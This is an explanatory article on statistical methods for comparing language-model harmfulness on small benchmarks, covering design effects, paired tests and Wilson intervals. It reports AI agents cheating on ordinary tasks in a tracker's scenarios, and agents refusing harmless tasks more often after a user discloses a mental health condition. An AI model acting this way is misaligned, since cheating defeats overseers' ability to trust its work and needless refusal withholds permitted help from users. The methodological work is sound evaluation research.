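# Statistical Tests for Small-Sample Comparisons of Model Harmfulness

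## What does a comparison of model harmfulness measure?

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons, harassment and other harms. That training can weaken when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new data), connects it to tools or rewrites its instructions. Safety researchers therefore measure how readily a model complies with harmful requests and compare the results across set-ups. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, the rate of harmful compliance was at least ten percentage points higher than in the model each came from.

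The significance of a ten-point change depends on the number of requests tested. Ten points is forty responses out of 400 but only three out of 30, and three responses can change for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. Safety comparisons often use only tens of requests, and statistical tests are designed to distinguish a real change from this kind of chance variation.

### One evaluation from start to finish

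*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tests whether an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as search and email) behaves differently when the user mentions a mental health condition. The study has the same parts as nearly every comparison of harmfulness.

A comparison of model harmfulness starts with a set of behaviours, each of them one harmful task. Yildirim took 176 from the AgentHarm benchmark. The conditions are the set-ups being compared. In the first, the agent received only the task. In the second, a short bio about the user's job and hobbies came before the task, and in the third, the same bio ended with a sentence disclosing a mental health condition. The task text, tools and scoring stayed the same. Each model attempted every task under every condition, and a judge scored each attempt. A judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another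 model; here the scoring relied on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each attempt had two outcomes: a harm score from 0 to 1 for how fully the agent carried out the task, and a yes-or-no label for whether it refused at any point.

Averaging over the 176 tasks gives the kind of table that appears in most papers of this type. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model | Condition | Mean harm score | Refusal rate |
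|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | No bio | 38.9% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Bio | 32.1% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Bio and disclosure | 29.2% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No bio | 51.8% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bio | 46.9% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Bio and disclosure | 45.1% | 43.2% |

The harm scores fall at every step and the refusals rise, but the disclosure itself accounts for only 2.9 points of DeepSeek's drop and 1.8 of Gemini's. Yildirim calls the disclosure's effect modest and not uniformly significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the apparent safety is a general reluctance to do the tasks, since agents also refused harmless versions more often. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no bio and 46.0% with the disclosure.

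### Where the behaviours come from

Three benchmarks supply many of the behaviours in this literature. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, assembled 510, of which 400 are text requests and 110 include an image. They set aside 100 for tuning attacks and defences and kept 410 for testing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, offer 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, with at least 50 in each. (A jailbreak is a way of wording or altering a request so that the model's safety training fails to stop it.)

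AgentHarm is harder to count. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) presents 110 base behaviours in four versions each, detailed or open-ended and with or without a hint about which tool to call first. The paper assigns 264 of the resulting 440 tasks to a public test set. However, the test cases in circulation number 176, and *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) traces them to 44 distinct scenarios in eight harm categories. Yildirim's 176 tasks are therefore 44 base behaviours in four wordings each, with five or six behaviours per category.

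### Yes-or-no outcomes and graded scores

In HarmBench, a classifier labels each response 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Mazeika and many others call the share of 1s the attack success rate. "Compliance rate" is a plainer name that also fits comparisons that involve no attack.

StrongREJECT's score is graded. The judge decides whether the model refused, then rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is. Souly and colleagues rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

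score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal sets the first factor, and therefore the whole score, to zero. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. AgentHarm also gives graded scores, but it uses a checklist for each task. For a task about ordering a forged passport, the checklist covers whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and sent a suitable email to the right address. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit.

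Graded scores are useful because models often partly comply with harmful requests. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied how models answer harmful requests after reading a web page. They scored responses from 1 to 5 because a safe-or-unsafe label would have hidden partial compliance. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 3.03 when the page's text was already in the prompt and 3.45 when the model fetched the same page with a tool.

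Researchers can always turn a graded score into a yes-or-no outcome by choosing a cut-off. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) counts scores of 3 and above on a 1-to-5 scale as harmful. The resulting compliance rate changes only when scores cross the cut-off, so it would jump from 0% to 100% if every response moved from 2 to 3 but stay the same if every response moved from 3 to 5.

It also matters a good deal which yes-or-no question the judge answers. The absence of a refusal is easy to detect, but it is a poor stand-in for harm, since a rambling or useless answer also counts as a non-refusal. When Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human raters, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.01 for their own rubric. The two kinds of measure can even disagree about direction. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs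 Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed a small Llama model through five rounds of fine-tuning and found that harmful responses became rarer while non-refusals became more common. A paper reporting only one of those measures would have told half the story, and no significance test would have revealed the other half. (Judges make mistakes too, which is a separate problem.)

### Paired and unpaired designs

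Yildirim's study used the same 176 tasks in every condition. This is a paired design, because each score under one condition can be matched to the score for the same task under another. In an unpaired design, each condition uses different behaviours, for example when a team splits its test set in two and uses one half per condition. A comparison can also be unpaired by accident. If an earlier paper published only an average, nobody can match its individual results to new ones, even when the behaviours were identical.

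Pairing helps because models engage in some behaviours much more readily than others. Almost any model will write a rude message, but few will help with a nerve agent. This variation can hide the effect of the condition in an unpaired comparison, whereas a paired one compares each behaviour with itself across conditions.

The kind of outcome and the kind of design together settle which of the standard small-sample tests applies:

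| Outcome | Same behaviours in both conditions | Different behaviours in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Graded score | Wilcoxon's signed-rank test | Mann-Whitney test |
| Yes or no | McNemar's test | Fisher's exact test |

### The statistical vocabulary

In a hypothetical example, a team tests a model on 40 behaviours before and after fine-tuning. The model gives a harmful response to 8 of them before and 16 after. It does so both times for 6 behaviours, only before fine-tuning for 2, only after for 10, and neither time for 22.

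The *effect size* is the size of the difference, in meaningful units. Here the compliance rates are 20% and 40%, so the effect size is 20 percentage points.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that fine-tuning made the model neither more nor less likely to comply. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In the example, 12 behaviours changed outcome, 10 in one direction and 2 in the other. If fine-tuning had no effect, each change was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 equally likely sequences, and 158 of those split 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction. So p = 158/4,096, or about 0.039. If the team had used different behaviours in each condition and got the same totals, the results would not have been paired, and Fisher's exact test would have given p = 0.087.

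Researchers usually call a result significant when p falls below 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, such as a finding that fine-tuning raised harmful compliance when it did not. With a threshold of 0.05, a sound test gives a false positive in at most 5% of comparisons where the null hypothesis is true. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. A study with 80% power to detect a 20-point rise in compliance will miss a real rise of that size one time in five. Small studies often have far less power, so finding "no significant increase in harm" on thirty behaviours is weak evidence that harm did not increase.

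A p-value is calculated by assuming that the fine-tuning had no effect, so a p-value of 0.039 does not mean there is a 3.9% chance that the fine-tuning was harmless. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that this error is widespread even among people with advanced statistical training, as is the belief that a significant effect must be large. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to such misinterpretations.

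A *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible sizes for the effect, which a p-value does not. For the 40 behaviours, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about 4 to 36 points, so the true rise might be very small or very large. Strictly, the 95% means that if the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true difference. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, warns that the large-sample formula is unreliable for small samples, and that AI companies tend to plot narrower intervals. Their error bars usually extend one standard error each way, a range that contains the true value only about 68% of the time. In the example, such a bar would run from 12 to 28 points and make the result look much more certain than it is.

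### These behaviours, or the ones they stand for?

Suppose the model in the example always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and ignore judge error. Then it complied with 8 of these 40 behaviours before fine-tuning and 16 after. Those counts are certain, so no statistical test is needed. Uncertainty arises when the team generalises to harmful requests it did not try.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, document AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark. *Generalised accuracy* is performance on all the potential items similar to those. Keller and colleagues worked with tests of knowledge and reasoning, where accuracy is the share of correct answers, but the distinction also applies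 to the share of harmful answers.

The two targets need different error bars. The common recipe divides the spread of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST's *New Report*, the web page that introduces the document, this gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Intervals for the generalised figure are wider because they also allow for the luck of which items the benchmark happens to include. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark and not in general. Even the narrower target carries some uncertainty when a model's answers vary from run to run. (The document's own preferred tool is a type of multilevel model.)

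Most safety questions are about how a model behaves in general. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model cares about how the model will respond to its users' requests, not about 44 AgentHarm scenarios in particular. The main exception is a fixed list of things a model must never do, where the question is only about the items on the list.

Generalising from a benchmark assumes that its behaviours resemble a random sample from some wider population, and mostly they don't. Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's behaviours by hand, using AI companies' usage policies as a guide. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the major providers' latest models refused, so StrongREJECT represents only the harmful requests that models of its time refused. A small p-value on either benchmark is evidence about similar requests, and how far it extends to real misuse is a matter of judgement.

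In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine one jailbreak that succeeds 65% of the time and another that succeeds 40% of the time. It is a descriptive claim to say that the first succeeded more often in the attacks the researchers ran. It is an inferential claim to say that it would also succeed more often on new requests, and a significance test can help assess this. It is an evaluative claim to say that the first jailbreak is better, or that one model is safer than another. Besides a test, an evaluative claim requires that the two rates estimate comparable quantities and that the judge capture what people mean by harm. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody would accept a new treatment because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, however large the trial. They find that published attack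 success rates often invite similar comparisons, for instance when one figure counts a single attempt per request and the other counts the best of many.

### How often benchmark papers use statistics

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, with the latest papers from 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

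Later writers, and Bean and colleagues in their own recommendations, describe the 16% as the share that did any statistical testing. But an error bar was enough to qualify, so the share that ran a significance test is at most 16% and probably lower. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the category that includes harmlessness, and the review gives no separate figure for them. The review also covers only papers that introduce a benchmark, so it excludes studies like Yildirim's, which used an existing benchmark to compare two conditions.

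## What counts as one independent observation?

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model, prompts it for 20 harmful behaviours and collects ten responses to each prompt. A language model's output is partly random, so repeated responses to the same prompt, known as generations, can differ. The first may be a refusal and the second harmful. The team now has 200 labelled responses, 60 of them harmful, but its sample size could be 200, 20 or 1, depending on what it wants to claim.

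| Claim | What the claim generalises over | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| This model responds harmfully to these 20 behaviours about 30% of the time | Generations | 200 |
| This model responds harmfully to requests like these about 30% of the time | Behaviours | 20 |
| Fine-tuning of this kind produces models that respond harmfully about 30% of the time | Trained models | 1 |

More responses make the first claim more precise, but the second needs more behaviours and the third needs more trained models. The largest number in a paper is usually the count of responses, which is the sample size only for the first claim.

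### Pseudoreplication

Pseudoreplication is the error of counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of separate things. If a trial takes the blood pressure of 20 patients ten times each, it has 200 readings but still only 20 patients. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which examines psychology experiments on language models, warns against the same mistake with repeated completions. The completions may be independent draws from one model's outputs, but treating them as independent participants inflates the sample size and narrows the confidence intervals.

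Paraphrases of a prompt are also not independent observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to any of them as a single unit, because they share a topic and a level of difficulty. For one of the paper's measurements, counting every row of data as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. Under the paper's rule, Yildirim's 176 AgentHarm tasks count as 44 units.

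Adaptive attacks are an extreme case. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

### The design effect

How much a repeated generation adds depends on how similar a model's responses to the same behaviour are. A second generation adds nothing if the model always responds to a behaviour in the same way, and it adds as much as a new behaviour if responses to one behaviour vary as much as responses to different ones. Real models fall between these extremes. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance in scores that lies between behaviours rather than between generations of the same behaviour.

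Call the total variance σ². The part between behaviours is ρσ² and the part within them is (1 − ρ)σ². When a team averages over n behaviours with m generations each, the first part averages out over only n behaviours, while the second averages out over all nm responses:

variance of the mean = ρσ²/n + (1 − ρ)σ²/(nm)

If all nm responses were independent, the variance would be σ²/(nm). Taking that out as a factor gives

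variance of the mean = σ²/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965, and notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for m when clusters differ in size. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

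Suppose ρ is 0.6 in the team's data. With a compliance rate of 30%, two responses to the same behaviour get the same label about 83% of the time, compared with 58% for responses to different behaviours. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 200 responses carry about as much information as 31 independent ones. Correcting for the clustering widens the 95% interval from about 24–36% to about 14–46%.

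Treating responses as independent when they aren't also gives significance tests too many false positives. Suppose the team compares two equally harmful models in an unpaired design, with 20 different behaviours for each, and enters all the responses as independent. The standard deviation of the test statistic is then about 2.5 times what the test assumes (the square root of 6.4). A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would give a significant result about 44% of the time.

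Collecting more generations per behaviour hardly helps. With 100 per behaviour, the team would have 2,000 responses, worth about 33 independent ones, and the effective sample size can never exceed n/ρ, which is 33.3 here. Ten more behaviours with one generation each would add nearly as much as the nine extra generations for every behaviour did, and would take 10 responses instead of 180.

Published values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 responses gave as much information as 407 independent ones. Even a low correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. Kaur points out that benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and that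 with 25 prompts per template, a ρ of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4.

Asking a judge to rate the same response again usually adds even less information, because a judge that misreads a response once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a model judge's repeated ratings were correlated at 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

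The effective sample size is useful for planning and for rough error bars, but it isn't a count. As Kaur notes, exact methods need a whole number of independent trials, so a team should not enter an effective sample size of 31 as the number of trials.

### Averaging before testing

The simple remedy is to average the scores of the ten generations for each behaviour and run the test on the 20 averages. In a paired comparison, each behaviour has one average per condition, and Wilcoxon's signed-rank test uses the 20 differences. This also works for yes-or-no labels, because the average of ten labels is the share of yes labels. McNemar's test doesn't work on these averages, since it needs a single yes or no for each behaviour in each condition.

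Treating 200 responses as a sample of 20 averages still makes use of the extra generations, because averaging over more responses makes the averages differ less by chance. In the example, the variance of the mean is the same whether one calculates it from the 20 averages or from 31.25 independent single responses.

Averaging discards the pattern of scores within each behaviour. An average of 0.5 could come from ten half-useful answers, or from five refusals and five fully harmful answers. A model with the second pattern is more dangerous when users are willing to repeat a request. Averaging also hides how reliable each behaviour's average is, so a behaviour with two usable generations counts as much as one with ten. Reporting each behaviour's highest score next to its average recovers some of the information about the pattern, and a multilevel model can recover much of the information about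 reliability.

A team that applies the design effect to a paired comparison needs the ρ of the paired differences, not of the raw scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares ways of giving feedback to a coding model, defines ρ this way. A behaviour that both models usually refuse lowers both scores, but this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If fine-tuning raised compliance equally on every behaviour, ρ for the differences would be zero even though ρ for the scores was 0.6. *Who Gets Named* leaves the ordinary design effect out of its comparisons between models because the models answered the same prompts and the correction would have gone in the wrong direction. Averaging by behaviour avoids the problem because the spread of the 20 differences already reflects any correlation.

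### How much responses vary from run to run

Many safety evaluations collect only one response per behaviour. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how reliable a single response is. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. (Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next word.) A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one kind of label.

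Larsen then took the most common of the 20 labels as the reference for each prompt and checked how often smaller samples agreed with it. A single response matched the reference 92.4% of the time. The majority label of three responses matched 95.0% of the time, and that of ten matched 97.8%.

The reference pools all four temperatures, so some of the disagreement comes from changing the temperature and not from chance at a fixed setting. Chance still affects labels at every setting, with 19.6% of prompts getting mixed labels at a temperature of 1 and 9.5% at zero, where Larsen suspects tiny differences in the arithmetic of graphics chips. The least stable prompts mostly asked for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, while prompts with words like "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than the rest. A benchmark about weapons might therefore give steadier labels than Larsen's figures suggest.

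At Larsen's average rate, about three labels in a set of 40 behaviours would differ from the model's usual label for that behaviour. Two runs of the same unchanged model would disagree on roughly three to six behaviours. In the earlier example, 12 of 40 behaviours changed outcome after fine-tuning, and sampling alone could explain a quarter to a half of those changes. A paired test is still valid because accidental changes are equally likely in both directions, but it has less power because real changes are harder to distinguish from accidental ones.

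### Why one fine-tuned model is a sample of one

Training is also random. A *random seed* is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, including the order in which a model sees its training examples. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each combination with five random seeds and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the model fulfilled 0.73 of the requests with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap of about 40 requests when only the seed differed. All the fine-tuned models were substantially more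 harmful than the originals, so the direction of the effect was much more dependable than its size.

The gaps can be far larger. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* gives results for each seed, and these are the rates of harmful compliance for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on three of its datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
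|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 59.0% | 34.4% | 47.2% |
| Code-Alpaca (programming) | 38.2% | 42.7% | 35.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A team that trained one model per dataset with the first seed would conclude that Alpaca damages safety much more than Code-Alpaca. With the second seed, it would conclude the opposite. Given enough behaviours, either difference would be statistically significant and would correctly describe the two models trained, but the two conclusions can't both be true of the datasets.

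Testing more behaviours would not resolve this, because it only reduces the error from the choice of behaviours. Reducing the error from the training run requires training more models. One model per condition gives no way to estimate that error, since any difference between the conditions might come from the method or from the random seed. Three seeds allow an estimate, but an imprecise one. The Alpaca runs average 46.9%, and the usual t-based 95% interval for the method's average is about 16% to 77%.

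Seeds do not always matter, since all three models in the GSM8K row refused almost everything. A team with only one run cannot tell whether its method's results would vary across seeds, as with Alpaca, or stay nearly the same, as with GSM8K.

In very small studies, random variation from training is mixed with random variation from sampling. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses ten prompts to test a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and its authors happened to train and evaluate one configuration twice. The refusal rate after the attack was 20% the first time and 40% the second, a difference of two responses. The harm score before the attack was 24 in one run and 32 in the other. The authors say they would first enlarge the test set and average over seeds.

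A single model per condition is enough when the claim is about that model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the new model scored better on a set of evaluations. That is a comparison of two particular models, and users will meet those models and not others that the same training might have produced. A paper that recommends a defence or warns against a kind of training data is making a claim about a method. It needs several trained models in each condition, and each model's average over the behaviours then counts as one observation. (If the claim is meant to cover other base models too, new seeds for the same base model won't be enough.)

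### Two published figures and their units

Published safety results often leave the unit of observation unclear. Kaur examines a figure from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. On a held-out set of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Four of 328 is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

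If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, which gives a rate per response between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, the model went wrong in about half of its samples in one of the four cases, so the true rate is probably between those two extremes.

Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment, because users receive responses, not prompts. This is right for a user who asks once, but for one who keeps trying until they get a harmful response, a rate per prompt over five attempts is closer to the real risk. A developer would therefore do well to publish both. Few disclosures provide the necessary data. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none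 that reported how similar repeated responses were.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

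For a claim about how often a model cheats in general, each scenario counts as one observation, so the sample size is 25 regardless of the number of runs. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, and so would an agent that cheated in one of every 25 runs in each scenario. The first agent's score would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a 26th scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports a wide interval, from 1.2% to 7.8%. If scenarios in the same environment tempt an agent in similar ways, the number of independent observations is closer to 11.

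## Why use exact and rank-based tests with a few dozen behaviours?

Most error bars in AI evaluation come from a formula that is accurate only for large samples. With a few dozen behaviours, the formula can make a result look far more certain than it is, especially when a model refuses nearly all of them. Exact tests replace the formula with a count of possible outcomes, and rank-based tests limit the influence of a few extreme scores.

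### The standard error bar

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard approach. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger, unseen population of questions and relies on the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the average of many independent scores follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, almost regardless of how the individual scores are distributed. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, which gives

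95% interval = average ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. For yes-or-no labels with an observed rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model complies with 8 of 40 harmful requests, the standard error is 0.063 and the interval runs from 7.6% to 32.4%. For paired comparisons, Miller applies the first formula to the differences on each question. This calculation gave the interval of 4 to 36 points in the earlier fine-tuning example.

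Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, is aimed at benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of questions, but a safety comparison may have 20 or 40.

### How the formula fails in small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the 95% normal-theory interval on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true success rates. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often in smaller samples.

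The interval can have zero width. If a model refuses all 30 harmful requests, then p = 0, the standard error is √(0 × 1/30) = 0, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this means the model never complies. Yet a model that complies with 2% of such requests would refuse all 30 about 55% of the time. When the observed rate is low but not zero, the interval can extend below 0%, which is impossible for a rate. For 3 harmful responses out of 40, it starts at −0.7%.

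A coverage of 92.5% may not sound alarming, but Bowyer and colleagues gave every true rate the same chance, and safety-trained models often have compliance rates near zero, where the formula does worst. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within ten points of either end. The table shows how often the normal-theory interval contained the true rate, next to an alternative called the Wilson interval:

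| Items | Normal-theory interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% |
| 80 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% |

The normal-theory interval failed less badly when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results. It contained the true rate 85% of the time with 15 items, 91% with 30 and 95% with 100.

### The Wilson interval

The normal-theory interval uses the observed rate to estimate its own standard error, so an observed rate of zero produces a standard error of zero. Edwin Wilson's interval, published in 1927, instead considers each possible true rate θ and calculates the standard error that θ would imply. It keeps every θ that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for the two end points gives

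(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

When p = 0, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²). Twenty refusals out of twenty are therefore compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 16%, and forty out of forty with a rate of up to 9%. For 8 harmful responses out of 40, the interval is 10.5% to 34.8%, slightly higher than the normal-theory interval and about as wide.

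Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one over the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Safety researchers have begun to use the Wilson interval. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reports it for safety rates measured mostly on 500 to 1,400 dialogues. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes it in a free software library for comparing models.

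The bootstrap, which many researchers would use instead, does not help here. It draws many new samples from the observed responses, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. If all 30 responses are refusals, every new sample also consists of 30 refusals, so the interval still has zero width. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no data, the ordinary bootstrap had almost the same coverage as the normal-theory interval.

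Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal-theory methods work well with thousands of items. They don't give a sample size above which these methods are safe, because it depends on the data. They argue that the better intervals are just as easy to calculate and no worse in large samples. They also note that a large benchmark often consists of small sub-tasks that need separate analysis. AgentHarm's harm categories are an example.

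### Counting rearrangements

The Wilson interval describes one compliance rate. Comparing two conditions calls for a test, and exact tests do this by counting possible outcomes. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) revisits an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A woman tasted eight cups of tea in random order and had to pick out the four in which the milk went in first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so if she could not taste the difference, she had a 1 in 70 chance of choosing the right four.

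The same reasoning works for a jailbreak. Suppose a team assigns eight behaviours at random, four to be tested with the jailbreak and four without. The model responds harmfully to all four with the jailbreak and to none without it. If the jailbreak makes no difference, those four behaviours would have produced harmful responses anyway, and they all landed in the same condition by chance. Two of the 70 ways to divide the eight behaviours put those four in the same condition, so Fisher's exact test gives p = 2/70, or 0.029.

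In a paired design, the labels can be swapped only within a behaviour, which reverses the sign of its difference. Suppose harmfulness scores rise by 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on five behaviours and fall by 0.1 on a sixth, for a total change of +1.9. Six behaviours have 2⁶ = 64 possible sign patterns. Only four give a total at least as far from zero: the observed pattern, the one in which all six scores rise, and the reverse of each. So p = 4/64, or 0.0625. The earlier coin-toss calculation, for the 12 behaviours that changed outcome after fine-tuning, was the same kind of count.

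The number of patterns grows quickly, reaching about a trillion for 40 pairs. Chandrahas's library lists every pattern for up to 12 items and samples patterns at random for more than 12.

### What justifies swapping the labels?

The count is valid only if the labels are *exchangeable*, meaning that every rearrangement would be as likely as the observed one if the condition had no effect. Fisher ensured this by randomising the order of the cups. Without randomisation, researchers must justify exchangeability themselves, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017).

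Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, show how a permutation test can mislead. In an Australian trial, six hospital wards lost their weekend health services one at a time, in random order, and the researchers measured how long patients stayed. Shuffling the order of the wards, which the trial had randomised, gave p = 0.083 for a simple difference in averages. Shuffling patients between wards instead gave a p-value that rounded to zero, but this relied on treating patients as interchangeable, which they were not because the wards had different specialties. Zhang and Zhao call tests of this second kind quasi-randomization tests, because the same calculation does not have the same justification without randomisation.

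Most paired comparisons of models are quasi-randomization tests, since each behaviour goes through both conditions. If the model's answers vary from run to run, there is a good argument for swapping the labels within a pair, because under the null hypothesis both responses come from the same distribution and their labels are arbitrary. The argument fails if anything else differs between the conditions, such as the judge's version or the limit on response length. A team can reduce this risk by collecting all the responses with the same settings, shuffling them and hiding the condition from the judge. In an unpaired design, it can also assign behaviours to conditions at random, as Fisher did with the cups.

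The argument is weaker for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Swapping then requires assuming that, if the condition has no overall effect, rises and falls of any given size are equally common across the wider population of requests.

### The smallest possible p-value

A p-value computed by counting arrangements cannot fall below a certain minimum. In the designs below, exactly one arrangement gives the most extreme result in each direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of arrangements.

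| Test | Data | Arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon's signed-rank | 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| Wilcoxon's signed-rank | 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
| Mann-Whitney or Fisher's exact | 3 against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Mann-Whitney or Fisher's exact | 4 against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |

With five pairs, the signed-rank test cannot give a p-value as low as 0.05, even if the model goes from refusing all five requests to complying fully with every one. Reporting "no significant difference" from such a design is uninformative, because no other result was possible. The same problem arises when each observation is a trained model. With three random seeds per condition, the Mann-Whitney test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however different the two sets of models are.

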